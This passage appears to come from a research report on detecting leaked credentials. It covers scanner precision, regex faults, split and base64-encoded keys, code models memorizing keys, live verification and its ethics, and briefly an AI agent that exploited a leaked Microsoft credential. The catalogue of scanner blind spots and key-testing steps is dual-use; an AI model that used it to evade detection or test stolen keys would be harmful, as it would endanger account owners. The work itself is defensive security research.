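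Errors in CredData do not explain the low precision. The researchers had another model look for credentials that the human labelers had missed, and correcting for these raised precision only to 75.0%. The known weaknesses that de Bourcy and colleagues list include false alarms on sample credentials, placeholders and hashes, and missed credentials in unfamiliar formats.

A separate test on artificial English sentences measured how much the model depends on context. When a credential stood alone, the model found 36% of the credential text. It found 71% when a clue such as "my password is" came before the credential, and 42% when the clue came after. These sentences are very different from ordinary code, where a variable name like `api_key` usually comes just before the value. But the results suggest that the model relies heavily on such names, and a code model writes the same names in front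 of invented keys.

### Precision when real credentials are rare

Half of the strings in Rahman and colleagues' test were real credentials, a much higher share than in everyday scanning. In the full SecretBench collection, 15.5% are real. Wang and colleagues had reviewers check 2,000 random TruffleHog findings from three code-hosting sites, and fewer than 3.4% were real.

If $\pi$ is the share of candidates that are real, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of false candidates that the classifier flags, then

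$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 100 of 10,000 candidate strings are real keys, a classifier with a recall of 98.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5% will find 98.5 of them on average. It will also flag 1.5% of the other 9,900, or 148.5 strings. Only 98.5 of its 247 alerts will be correct, a precision of about 40%.

These two rates are assumptions. The fine-tuned LLaMA model had a recall of 97.5% and flagged only 0.27% of the false candidates, so it would do better.

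| Share of candidates that are real | Precision with 98.5% recall, 1.5% false alarms | Precision with LLaMA's measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 15.5% | 92% | 98.5% |
| 3.4% | 70% | 93% |
| 1% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 27% |

On the balanced test, both classifiers have an F1 of about 0.985. When one candidate in a hundred is real, 40% of one classifier's alerts are correct, compared with 79% of the other's. F1 on a balanced test is therefore a poor predictor of how many false alarms a user will get.

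The 79% precision is uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.7%, which gives a precision between 59% and 93%. Argus raised two false alarms among about 40 false candidates, a rate of roughly 5%. If 3.4% of the candidates were real, about 40% of its alerts would be right, but the plausible range is from under 20% to about 85%.

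The calculation assumes that false candidates in everyday use are as hard to recognize as those in the test, but many are probably easier. In Wang and colleagues' survey, TruffleHog's rules for GitHub and GitLab produced 72.4% of all findings, and many of these were commit IDs or default settings. A classifier that recognized commit IDs would remove a large share of the false alarms.

CredSweeper runs a machine-learning model after its filters and reports a candidate only if the predicted probability exceeds a threshold. Users can also change this threshold, and a higher one gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The scanner's developers used CredData to choose the preset thresholds, so these may not suit a project with a different mix of strings.

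### Whether context can reveal an invented key

A comment, a file name or a payment call can help a reader decide whether someone meant a string as an example or as a working credential. Such context does not help distinguish an invented key from a memorized one, because the code around both looks the same. In the Copilot test, the tool filled a gap in a real file, so the surrounding lines were identical whether it copied the new string or invented it.

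Bayes' rule separates what the string contributes from what the context contributes. Let $s$ be the string and $c$ the code around it:

$$\frac{P(\text{memorized} \mid s, c)}{P(\text{invented} \mid s, c)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{memorized}, c)}{P(s \mid \text{invented}, c)} \times \frac{P(\text{memorized} \mid c)}{P(\text{invented} \mid c)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how likely this string is under each explanation. For someone who can't search the training data or see the model's probabilities, a random-looking string is about equally likely under both, so the ratio is close to 1. The ratio is noticeably different from 1 only when the string has an unusual pattern, such as the repetitions models tend to produce when they invent keys.

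The second ratio is the contribution of the context. It can vary because models have memorized more keys of some types than of others, but it is the same for every string that could fill a given gap, so it cannot identify the memorized string. The exact code also seems to matter little, since a plausible key in the Copilot test was about as likely to be a copy when the prompt was short and handwritten as when it came from a real file.

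Context helps most when a model recites a long passage together with the key. If an answer contains a company's server names, its internal function names and a key, the key is more likely to be copied too. Searching public code for the rest of the passage could then confirm the source, even if the key has since disappeared. This works only when the model wrote the surrounding code, because if a programmer or researcher supplied it, a match shows only where the prompt came from.

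The published accuracy figures do not show whether classifiers can tell real keys from invented ones, because the test sets contain few or no keys that a code model invented. SecretBench dates from 2023, and Wang and colleagues took their 97 candidates from a copy of GitHub made in June 2022, a year after Copilot's launch. Some classifiers are even trained on data that leads them to accept invented keys. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained their filter for ChatGPT conversations on 50,000 computer-generated strings labeled as real secrets, so by design it treats a convincing invented key as real. OpenAI made part of Privacy Filter's training data by varying the format of known examples and inserting the results into natural text.

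Looking at the whole project can make a scanner more likely to mistake an invented key for a real one. Suppose a coding agent writes an invented private key into a file and then writes a payment module that loads it. Argus would find the reference and the payment code but no sign of a test, and would probably report the key as a genuine leak.

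## Unusual formats and credentials split across lines or files

A filter or classifier can judge a string only after a scanner has picked it out of the text, and scanners miss many working credentials. A database password can be any text its owner chose. Some services issue keys of 32 hexadecimal digits, which look the same as file hashes, and companies often generate internal tokens in formats that no scanner's rules describe. A connection string begins with a recognizable scheme such as `mongodb://`, but the password inside it has no fixed format. A scanner can miss even a key with a clear format if an unexpected punctuation mark follows it or if a programmer wrote it in two parts.

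Credentials without a known format are common in the settings of AI coding tools. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports on Hush Security's study of about 82,000 public files that connect coding agents to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of the hardcoded credentials in these files, 55% had no format that identifies the issuer, and many of those were tokens for companies' internal servers. Hush recognized them by their length, their randomness and the names next to them. It did not test them, so the 55% may include strings that grant no access.

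### Credential types that GitHub does not block by default

GitHub's push protection blocks an upload only if it contains a type of credential on a list that GitHub has chosen for its low rate of false alarms. Truffle Security found that 51.8% of the live credentials in its scan of The Stack v3, or about 282,000, are of types that push protection does not block by default. They include 51,067 MongoDB connection strings and 33,343 Google API keys. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* adds 11,465 live connection strings for PostgreSQL and 1,806 for MySQL, both also database systems. Truffle Security estimates that push protection has roughly halved the rate at which credentials of the listed types reach public code.

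The uncovered share of 51.8% depends on which version of GitHub's default blocking list is used. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) announced in April that patterns for Google Cloud now block uploads by default. Truffle Security counts its largest group, 69,041 Google Cloud service account credentials, as covered. If GitHub began blocking this type by default only in April, it did not block these credentials when programmers uploaded them, and the uncovered share at that time was closer to 65%.

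GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* classifies connection strings and private keys as generic because no single company issues them. GitHub rates the precision of these patterns as high, but it has no issuer to check a match with. GitHub's *Configuring which secret scanning patterns are included in push protection* (2025) describes how an organization with a paid license can change which patterns block uploads. To help with the choice, GitHub shows how many alerts each pattern has raised, how often people dismissed them as false, and how often programmers overrode the block.

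The check can also miss credentials of a listed type. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope*, it may not recognize older versions of a token. It skips uploads of more than 50 megabytes to public repositories and can time out on smaller ones.

### One prefix for public and billable Google keys

A website that displays a Google map sends its Maps key to every visitor's browser, so Google intends that key to be public. A Gemini key lets anyone who has it run up charges on the owner's account. Both keys begin with `AIzaSy`, so a format pattern cannot distinguish them. GitHub lists Google API keys and Gemini keys as separate types, but Truffle Security found that push protection blocks neither.

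False alarms may be why GitHub doesn't block every string with the Google prefix. Truffle Security excluded more than three million Google keys as harmless and counted 33,343 live ones. At that ratio, only about one block in 90 would stop a live key that Truffle Security considers sensitive, and programmers would probably learn to override the warning.

The division between harmless and sensitive keys is uncertain. Cybernews quotes Truffle Security as writing that it never tested the three million keys, so it cannot rule out that some also work for Gemini. Cybernews also gives 69,041 as the number of live Gemini keys, but in Truffle Security's post that is the number of service account credentials.

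### Finding passwords by their surroundings

In October 2026, GitHub began to extend push protection to passwords. Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) describes a private preview of a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model, that can assess a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds. Push protection currently blocks about 30% of the new credentials that GitHub detects, and GitHub finds the rest only after they are uploaded. GitHub says the classifier could more than double the number of credentials that push protection can block.

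The classifier still depends on regular expressions, which first select strings that resemble passwords or tokens, as Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026) explains. The classifier then scores each string using the file's path, the variable names and the nearby code. A password that matches none of the expressions never reaches the classifier.

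In GitHub's own test, the new system had 13% higher precision and 19% higher recall than the language-model system it replaced. The article does not give the baseline values, so the share of passwords the classifier misses is unknown. GitHub kept strings from the same repository together when it split the data for training and testing, a precaution that Rahman and colleagues do not report.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, announced in *API tokens now detectable by secret scanning tools* (2026) that its tokens now have a recognizable format, as GitHub's and Vercel's already did. The change helps only with new tokens, because existing ones keep their old format.

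### Keys that a scanner recognizes by the service's name

A key without a prefix often appears near the name of the service that issued it. For example, Azure API Management, a Microsoft product that controls access to a company's APIs, issues 32-character subscription keys that programs send in a header called `Ocp-Apim-Subscription-Key`. A scanner can look for a word such as "Apim" and then check nearby values of the right length, which lets it ignore most of the file hashes in a web application. Gorijala's SecretSifter has 52 rules that require a service's name nearby.

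Gorijala tested the scanner on 198 values from the JavaScript of 56 web applications at one organization. Fifty-four of the values were API Management keys.

| Scanner | Values found, of 198 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 158 | 24 |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 |

SecretFinder searches for general patterns, such as any 32 hexadecimal digits, without a comparable check of the surrounding text. Most of its false alarms were build identifiers and similar strings.

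The test favors SecretSifter because Gorijala wrote the scanner, assembled the test and developed some of the rules knowing which types of credentials the organization used. When Gorijala added six rules for those types to four of the other scanners, the best of them did about as well as SecretSifter on plain text. Most of the gap there therefore came from missing rules, which a user can add.

The rest of SecretSifter's advantage comes from 37 encrypted settings that the applications sent to the browser along with the decryption key. SecretSifter decrypted them all, and no other scanner in its default configuration found any.

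The test also counted 40 identifiers, such as application IDs, that are not secret by themselves. *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala's companion study of the same organization, excludes such identifiers. In that study, none of nine scanners found the 27 credentials that only the human reviewers had spotted.

### How the text around a key affects detection

Scanner developers usually test a rule on one or two sample keys in quotation marks, each ending in a letter or digit. A rule can pass this test and still miss keys in other positions. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, by the independent researcher Shweta Mishra, describes a more thorough test.

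Mishra generated keys from each rule's regular expression and placed them in up to twelve contexts, with 120 keys for each combination of rule and context. The contexts included settings files, web addresses, lists and function calls, and in two of them the key ended in an underscore or a hyphen. Every key matches the expression it was generated from, so any miss is a fault in the rule. Mishra also recorded which rule raised each alert, because a general entropy rule sometimes catches a key that the key's specific rule missed and gives it a lower severity.

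The first scanner tested was Mishra's own, GitHub Autopilot, using 24 of its 43 rules. In eleven of the twelve contexts, the correct rule matched at least 99.7% of the keys. The exception was a hyphen at the end of the key. Five rules allow one, and all five had problems with it.

The rule for Google API keys requires 35 letters, digits, underscores or hyphens after the prefix, followed by a word boundary (`\b`). If a key ends in a hyphen and the next character is a quotation mark, there is no boundary between them, because neither is a letter, digit or underscore, and the rule misses the key.

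| Type of credential | Keys ending in a hyphen that its rule matched | Share of all such keys that the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| SendGrid API key | 0% | 1 in 64 |
| Google API key | 0% | 1 in 64 |
| OpenAI API key | 84% | 1 in 404 |
| JSON Web Token, HS384 signature | 88% | 1 in 548 |
| Google OAuth token | 89% | 1 in 591 |

The last column assumes that the final character is equally likely to be any of the 64 in the alphabet. The general entropy rule caught the Google API keys but gave them a lower severity. It missed the SendGrid keys because they contain a dot, which the rule does not allow, so the scanner raised no alert for them.

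The other three rules set a minimum length instead of an exact one, so they can usually still match by leaving out the hyphen. They then report the key without its last character, which the service would reject even if the real key worked.

JSON Web Tokens, which websites use to keep users logged in, can never end in a hyphen if they have an HS256 signature, because of how the signature is encoded. The signature has 256 bits, and base64 stores six bits in each character. The first 42 characters hold 252 bits, and the last holds the remaining four followed by two zeros. The last character's position in the base64 alphabet, counted from zero, must therefore be a multiple of 4, but the hyphen is at position 62.

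Mishra corrected the five rules by replacing `\b` with a condition that the next character is not a letter, digit or underscore. An earlier attempt also forbade a hyphen after the key, which fixed the original problem but made the SendGrid and Google rules miss every key with a suffix such as `-backup`. Mishra found this fault only by running a further test on the corrected rules.

### What Gitleaks and TruffleHog missed

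Mishra found that Gitleaks can also miss a credential because of the character that follows it. For six of the nine types of credentials it detected, including AWS key IDs, that character had to be on a short list that includes quotation marks, spaces, semicolons and line ends. The list leaves out commas, closing brackets and the `&` that separates values in a web address. Gitleaks therefore found a key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but not in `f(AKIA...)`.

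The second example is rare in working code, because most languages require quotation marks around text and Gitleaks accepts the closing mark. The omission matters more in web addresses, logs and comma-separated data. It could also matter in a chatbot's answer, where a key may come at the end of a sentence, because the list doesn't include a period.

TruffleHog had no trouble with punctuation, but it recognized only six of the ten credential types that all three scanners were supposed to detect. It always reported an AWS key ID when the secret key was nearby, but never when the ID appeared alone. It found 67% of the test keys when each file held one credential, 83% when Mishra added the second half of each pair, 100% when several credentials shared a file, and 83% in a realistic settings file.

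TruffleHog's behavior is reasonable for someone looking for usable leaks, because an AWS key ID does not work without the secret key. A researcher counting memorized strings would also want to know about the ID.

Mishra's results do not establish which scanner is best. Each scanner found either all or none of the keys of a given type, so the comparison rests on ten types rather than hundreds of keys. The differences in recall could therefore be due to chance. Mishra also used 2024 versions of Gitleaks and TruffleHog and turned off TruffleHog's live tests.

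The number of false alarms depends heavily on which code is scanned. On the four open-source projects, Gitleaks raised 61, TruffleHog 68 and Autopilot 10. But one of the projects was Autopilot's own repository, which contains many sample keys that Autopilot has rules to skip. Without that repository, the totals were 12 for Gitleaks, 27 for TruffleHog and still 10 for Autopilot. On 700 harmless lines that Mishra had put together for another test, Autopilot raised 17 false alarms and the other two raised none.

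### A key joined from two strings

Many projects limit line length, so programmers break long strings in two. A 40-character GitHub token might appear as two 20-character strings with a plus sign between them. The program joins them when it runs, but the file never contains the whole token as one string.

The format pattern for GitHub personal access tokens requires `ghp_` followed by 36 characters without a gap, so it matches neither half of a token split in two. Both halves are also too short to reach an entropy threshold of 4.5. A keyword rule with a threshold of 3.5 may report the first half if the variable has a name like `api_token`, but the alert would show a generic label and only half the token.

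A scanner can catch the simplest split credentials by joining neighboring strings before it applies its patterns. Joining does not help when one part comes from another file or from a function that runs later.

### Private keys that span many lines

The usual text format for a private key spans several lines. It starts with a header such as `-----BEGIN PRIVATE KEY-----`, followed by the key in base64, broken into lines of about 64 characters, and then a footer. A scanner that checks one line at a time can't match a pattern for the whole block.

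A private key spans several lines, so many scanners search for its header, which fits on one line. GitHub identifies one of its private-key types by this header. A rule that checks only the header also flags a manual that shows the header above a row of dots in place of the key. An entropy test can flag every line of the key separately and produce two dozen alerts for one credential.

Some settings files, such as Google's service account files, store the entire key as a single string in which the two characters `\n` mark each line break. A pattern that requires actual line breaks doesn't match the key, although a search for the header still finds it.

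### Encoded credentials

Programs often encode values in base64 before storing or sending them. Anyone can reverse the encoding, so it does not protect a credential, but it changes the characters that a scanner's format patterns match.

Base64 turns each group of three characters into four, so a key's encoded form depends on where the key starts within a group. If AKIA starts at the beginning of a group, the encoded text contains `QUtJQ`. If it starts one character later, the text contains `FLSU`, and if it starts two characters later, `BS0lB`. A scanner has to search for all three forms or decode every string that might be base64. Decoding is more thorough but takes longer, and it has to be repeated if someone encoded the value twice.

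An entropy rule can still flag an encoded key, because the encoded text looks varied, but it cannot identify the type of credential. GitHub's scanner recognizes only some types when they are encoded in base64. These include AWS key pairs and Anthropic API keys, but not Alibaba Cloud key pairs. Mishra did not test encoded credentials and expects that testing them would expose another group of faults.

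### A completion that arrives in pieces

Most language model services send the answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it. A 20-character AWS key ID may arrive in six or seven pieces. If a scanner checks each piece separately, no piece will match the pattern for a key ID.

The scanner has to keep enough earlier text to find credentials split between chunks of output. For AWS key IDs, it needs the previous 19 characters. To prevent the user from seeing any part of a key, it must also hold back a possible match until the match is confirmed or ruled out. This delay is short for an AWS key ID but longer for GitHub's newer tokens, which have about 520 characters, and for private keys, which are even longer.

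A rule that sets a minimum length rather than an exact one can match before the whole key has arrived. For example, a rule that requires at least 50 characters matches at the fiftieth, even if the key continues. A program that masked the match immediately and then started a new search would output the rest of the key unmasked.

Scanners can also miss credentials when a coding agent changes a file in several steps. An agent might add a key ID in one edit and the secret key in the next. A scanner that checks only newly added lines would never check the two together, but one that rereads the whole file would.

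### Pairs in different files

Programmers often keep a key ID in a settings file and the secret key elsewhere. GitHub raises an alert for such a pair only if both parts are in the same file, so it raises none if a programmer uploads them in different files or uploads only one. According to the documentation, this rule reduces false alarms, since neither part gives access without the other.

A scanner that paired key IDs with possible secrets across files would have to check many wrong combinations. If a repository contained three AWS key IDs and 2,000 strings of 40 characters, most of them commit IDs, the scanner would have 6,000 pairs to check, and at most three would normally be right.

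Some services require more than two values to log in. In the applications that *Secrets That Survive Everything* covers, a program needed a client ID, a client secret, the API address and the organization's tenant ID to log in to Microsoft's cloud. In 63 of the 113 applications, one JavaScript file contained all four. Web build tools merge many source files and settings into one file, so values that were separate in the repository can end up together on the published site.

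### Following a value to the place where the program uses it

Data-flow analysis can connect parts of a credential that are far apart by tracing values from where they are defined (the sources) to the calls that use them (the sinks). For example, one file may define a user name and a password, and a second file may import both and pass them to `db.connect` along with a server address. The analysis follows all three values to that call and reports them as one credential.

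This method works even when the password does not look random. A password like "123456" is easy to overlook, but if the program uses it to log in to a database on a public address, it matters more than a long random password for a test database on the programmer's own computer.

*AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) examined where database credentials appear relative to their server addresses. In a random sample of 100, the credential and the address were in the same string in 54 cases, in separate strings on one line in 20, on different lines of one file in 19, and in different files in 7. These figures do not show how often the two halves of a key pair are separated, because the sample covers only credentials and their servers.

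AssetHarvester combines three methods. Regular expressions find complete connection strings. Data-flow analysis follows separate values into the functions of 12 Python packages for database access. If a program reads the values from a settings file, the analysis identifies the names of the settings it reads, and AssetHarvester looks them up in that file. If neither method can connect a credential to a server, AssetHarvester searches the three lines above and below the credential for an address with a similar variable name.

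Basak and colleagues tested AssetHarvester on 1,791 credentials from 188 repositories in SecretBench, after identifying each credential's server by hand. It linked 1,626 of them to the right server. Regular expressions alone produced 1,090 of these links, data-flow analysis alone produced 404, and the search of nearby lines produced 111. The other 21 came from both regular expressions and data-flow analysis. AssetHarvester also made 34 wrong links, none from data-flow analysis.

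A second comparison required scanners only to find the database credentials, without linking them to servers. Basak and colleagues report a precision of 92% and a recall of 90% for AssetHarvester. Among nine other scanners, the highest precision was 49% and the highest recall was 40%. GitHub's scanner found none of the credentials because it had no patterns for database credentials at the time. The counts printed beside AssetHarvester's 92% precision, 2,298 correct alerts and 89 false ones, would instead give 96%.

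The results may be somewhat optimistic because Basak and colleagues used a sample of the same data to design the tool. They also ran it on 15 other repositories and asked the programmers about the links it found, and 15 of the 18 who answered agreed.

Data-flow analysis has to be built for a particular programming language, and AssetHarvester uses it only for Python. It found 8 of 25 credentials for Microsoft's SQL Server, largely because programs in other languages used them. The analysis covers only the latest version of a project and ignores comments, where programmers sometimes leave old passwords. It also fails to trace values when the code to be called is determined only at run time.

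Like Argus, AssetHarvester cannot trace a password when a chatbot's short code sample reads it from a missing settings file.

### Split credentials in the output of code models

The experiments with Copilot, StarCoder2 and newer models counted individual strings. Their results do not show how often a model broke a key into parts or wrote both halves of a credential pair.

In the Copilot test, a memorized AWS key ID counted as a match whether or not the model could also produce the corresponding secret key.

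To measure how often models reproduce usable pairs of key ID and secret key, researchers would have to ask for both and check that they belong to the same account. A public file containing both strings would be good evidence of this, but finding them in unrelated projects would not, because a model could combine one owner's key ID with another owner's secret key.

A model could also write a memorized ID next to an invented secret key. Both would have the right format and be in the same file, so a scanner that pairs credentials by location could report a leak even though the pair would not work.

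## Testing whether a credential still works

A scanner has to send a request to the service that issued a key ID and a secret key to find out whether they belong together and still work. This test is called live verification, and Truffle Security's counts of live keys in training data depend on it. Leon's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* says that TruffleHog has such a test for each of the more than 800 types of credentials it detects.

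### One AWS key, step by step

Suppose a code model writes an AWS key ID and, two lines later, a string of 40 characters.

1. The scanner finds the key ID by its prefix, AKIA.
2. It searches the nearby text for the partner string. If it finds no possible secret key, it has nothing to test.
3. It sends AWS a request called GetCallerIdentity, which asks whose key this is. The request contains the key ID and a signature that the scanner computes from the secret key, but not the secret key itself.
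4. AWS computes the signature from its own copy of the secret key. If the two signatures agree, it replies with status code 200, the account number and the user's name. Otherwise it replies with an error, usually 403.
5. The scanner records the pair as accepted, refused or undetermined.

AWS's GetCallerIdentity call is free and changes nothing in the account. It works even for a key with no other permissions, so it tests only whether AWS recognizes the key.

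Most other services expect the whole key in the request. To test a key for Doppler, which stores credentials for its customers, TruffleHog requests the user's basic profile. Tailscale, which sells private networks, has a web address just for scanners to test its keys.

A service's reply can be hard to interpret. Zenscrape, a web-scraping service, returns code 429 ("too many requests") when a customer has used up an allowance, so TruffleHog treats a key as valid if the reply is either 200 or 429. At another service, 429 may mean only that the scanner has sent too many requests. The payment company Braintree almost always returns 200, so the scanner has to read the text of the reply to find out whether the key is valid. To test a database password, the scanner has to log in to the database, and it may have to try again with different encryption settings.

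TruffleHog gives each result one of three labels. According to the tutorial site Agentic AI Secured, "verified" means the service accepted the credential, "unknown" means the test ended in an error, and "unverified" means no test took place. But Hugging Face (2024), which runs TruffleHog on uploads, tells users that a key they have replaced should also appear as "unverified." The label therefore covers both keys that a service refused and strings that nobody tested. GitLab's *Secret Detection Validity Checks* describes the clearer labels "active," "inactive" and "unknown."

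### What an acceptance proves

If a service accepts a key, the service issued it and the key was active when tested. A model that writes such a key almost certainly copied it, but it may have done so from the conversation or a settings file, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the model memorized the key.

A key can also be accepted without opening anything of value. The sample output in Truffle Security's instructions for TruffleHog contains a verified AWS key whose user name begins with "canarytokens.com." That site issues decoy keys, which do nothing except alert their owner when someone tries them. In *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), the source of the August test of 10,616 keys, Truffle Security looked up the July spending of the accounts it could read. The median was three cents, but nine accounts had spent more than $10,000.

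Even the owner can be wrong about what a key allows. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for credentials. They found a GitHub token belonging to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many makers of drones and toys use. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public projects, then checked and found that it gave full access.

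A service may also accept a key that its owner never meant to keep private. The two Stripe test keys from the Copilot experiment work because Stripe publishes them for anyone to use.

### What a refusal leaves open

A service may refuse a key because its owner revoked it, because it expired or because it never existed. Many services give the same reply in all three cases, but some are more specific. Stripe has a separate error code for expired keys, which would prove that it once issued the key. AWS returns one error code if it has no active key with the given ID and another if the ID exists but the signature is wrong. The signature error would reveal a memorized key ID that a model had combined with an invented secret key. AWS sends status code 403 with both errors, so a researcher who reads only the status code can't tell them apart.

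A valid pair can also fail because of how the scanner tests it. TruffleHog's developers found by experiment that if a scanner tests the same AWS key ID with two different secret keys within five seconds, AWS refuses the second pair even if it is correct. A comment in TruffleHog's source code, quoted in a discussion of a change proposed by abmussani (2025), describes this behavior. A scanner can easily trigger it when several possible secret keys are near one ID.

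Some servers accept connections only from inside a company's network. SailPoint's *Validity Status & Triage*, the documentation of a security product, labels credentials for these servers "Unreachable" and lists "Maybe" for whether someone could use them. An attacker already inside the network could use them.

A test may also fail because the service has blocked the tester. When Demir and colleagues began to monitor the leaked keys, 1,405 were still on the websites, but they could confirm only 1,175 as working. They suspect that Alibaba, RazorPay and Twilio had blocked their address. Counting every failed test as a revocation could have added up to 230 false revocations to their figures.

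A request can fail even when the credential works. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes an attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An AI agent found a leaked credential for Microsoft's cloud, but its requests to a store of other secrets failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the same credential and the right version.

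The share of candidate keys that a service rejects depends mostly on the key's format. Demir and colleagues found roughly two million candidates for 14 services, which accepted 1,748 of them, or 0.09%. About 1.9 million of these candidates matched TruffleHog's broad pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matches tracking IDs and file hashes, and GitHub accepted 119. Telegram's tokens have a distinctive structure, and Telegram accepted 85% of the candidates for its service.

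For AWS, the share was 19%. Demir and colleagues describe the refused keys as well formed but already revoked or replaced. That is plausible for most of them, but you can't tell a revoked key from a convincing dummy by its status code.

### The memorized but revoked key

Suppose a programmer publishes a GitHub token in 2022 and revokes it a year later without deleting the file. A model trains on the file in 2024 and writes the token into someone else's program in 2026. The token has the right format and checksum, and a search of public code finds it. But GitHub no longer accepts it, so a scanner set to report only verified credentials raises no alert.

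That is the right result for a company looking for leaks, because nobody can use the token. For a researcher studying memorization, the token is as good an example as a live one, because training does not distinguish working keys from revoked ones. A model that reproduces this token could also reproduce a live one that occurred equally often in similar code. Revoked keys are even better for this research, because studying them carries no risk of entering a stranger's account.

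Testers therefore have to record the service's reply separately from the result of the public code search. The table covers cases where the model wrote a randomly generated key that was not in its prompt or any file it had read.

| Reply from the service | The key was in public code before training | No match in public code |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Memorized and live | Live, and probably memorized from code that is no longer public |
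| Refused | Memorized, and probably revoked | Invented, or memorized and since deleted and revoked |
| Undetermined | Memorized, may still work | Origin and status both unknown |

A study that counted only keys the service still accepts would miss many memorized ones. It would miss about four out of five if the AWS keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites are typical and most of the refused ones really are revoked. Nie and colleagues avoided much of this error in their study of StarCoder2 by also counting keys they found on GitHub.

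The result also depends on when a researcher tests the key. A key can stop working before the model trains on it, or between the day the model writes it and the day of the test. Ayrey reports that 6,121 of the 6,802 MongoDB logins from the scan of Hugging Face's datasets "still connected" at a later check. The other 10% had stopped working or their servers were down. A key that fails may also work again later, because AWS customers can switch keys off and on. Truffle Security's *Exported Secrets Column Definitions* ties the "verified" label to the date TruffleHog last saw the credential.

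### Credentials that nobody can test

GitGuardian words a widely quoted figure of 46% from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) in three ways. The full report states that companies miss 46% of critical secrets if they use validation alone to decide what to fix. The summary page states that 46% of critical leaked secrets "lack validation checkers." The press release (GitGuardian, 2026) states that about 46% have "no vendor-provided validation mechanism."

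The full report supports only the claim that GitGuardian has no working test for these credentials. The press release makes the strongest claim, implying that the issuing services offer no way to test them. GitGuardian sometimes lacks a test because no single service issued the credential, as with most passwords and private keys. In other cases, nobody has written the test yet. GitGuardian has come across more than 1,270 providers that issue keys, and it calls keeping up with them "a catch-up game."

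The 46% applies only to secrets that GitGuardian rates as critical, meaning they score at least 85 out of 100 on its own risk scale. The figure appears to come from open incidents at the company's business customers, so it is not the share of all leaked credentials that nobody can test. GitGuardian also counts 1.3 million secrets that it can't validate. It rates 17,000 of these as critical and another 80,000 as high risk, so more than nine in ten fall below both levels. The company sells a product that ranks leaks by risk, so it benefits from the argument that validation is not enough.

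Counting untested credentials can also understate the share that works. GitGuardian found 80,000 credentials on GitLab servers and in collections of software packages that companies had left open to the internet by mistake. About 10,000, or one in eight, were valid. But 51,000 were generic credentials, such as passwords, which GitGuardian says it can't validate automatically. Of the 29,000 it could have tested, about a third were valid.

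A tester can check some private keys without contacting the owner's server. A website proves its identity with a certificate that contains the public half of a key pair, and public logs list these certificates. Anyone who has the private key can compute the public half and look it up. GitGuardian and Google did this with a million leaked private keys and matched 4.5% of them to trusted certificates. In September 2025, 2,600 of those certificates were still valid. The method doesn't work for keys that programmers use only to log in to servers, because the logs don't list them.

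### How long leaked credentials keep working

GitGuardian retests the same group of leaked credentials every year. Of those it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. These figures are a better guide to how long a leaked key lasts than the median age of 784 days in The Stack v3, which covers only keys that still worked. But they leave out credentials that GitGuardian couldn't test and keys whose owners cancelled them before the first test.

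A chart on GitGuardian's summary page also shows that 66% of the credentials from 2023 were still valid, as were 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. If these are the years in which GitGuardian found the credentials, almost a quarter of the newest group stopped working within about a year. The 2022 group had three more years in which to be revoked, but lost only 13 percentage points more. Owners who replace a leaked key therefore seem to do so early, and a key that still works after a year will probably still work a year later.

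### What it costs to test a stranger's key

A live test logs in with someone else's credential, even if it reads only the account's name. Many countries have laws against unauthorized access to computers, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States, and a researcher's good intentions don't necessarily make the login lawful.

The test can also alarm the key's owner. Datadog's *TruffleHog user agent observed in AWS* describes a rule that searches a company's AWS logs for TruffleHog's GetCallerIdentity requests, because attackers also use the tool. The owner can't tell from such a log entry whether a researcher or a thief has the key. The security firm Compass Security recommends switching off live tests in its own scanning tool for privacy or operational security.

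Whoever runs the test learns which keys work. If the maker of a coding assistant tested every key the assistant produced, it would accumulate strangers' live credentials, which it would have to protect or delete. Testing a database connection string is also risky because the scanner sends the password to the server address in the string. If a model has combined a real password with a made-up address, that server could belong to anyone.

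GitLab can immediately check in its database whether its own tokens still work, but it has to wait for an outside service to check keys from AWS, Google Cloud and Postman. These checks run in the background and usually take less than a minute.

### Where research teams drew the line

Some researchers never use the keys they find. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive data in public collections of web addresses, did not test the API keys in those addresses. To learn whether opening a leaked password-reset link would change anything, the researchers created links of the same kind with their own accounts and tried those. Zhao and colleagues used their own keys and did not test the six keys from other companies' models.

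Huang and colleagues tested only keys for practice payments. Researchers can also ask the service for permission before testing keys. *Don't Leak Your Keys* (2023) examined secret keys in mini-programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat. The researchers reported a few leaked keys to Tencent, which owns WeChat, and tested the rest only after the company had agreed to their approach. They limited their request rate and attacked only their own accounts. Asking first works well when one company issues all the keys, but a researcher with keys from hundreds of services would need an agreement with each one.

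Demir and colleagues tested every key they found for their 14 services. They first read the code of TruffleHog's tests to make sure none of the requests changed anything, and they report judging validity by the status code alone. For the GitHub tokens, they also looked up which repositories each token could open. The 119 tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. These figures are much stronger evidence of danger than a count of accepted keys, but to get them the researchers had to use the tokens to request information about private projects.

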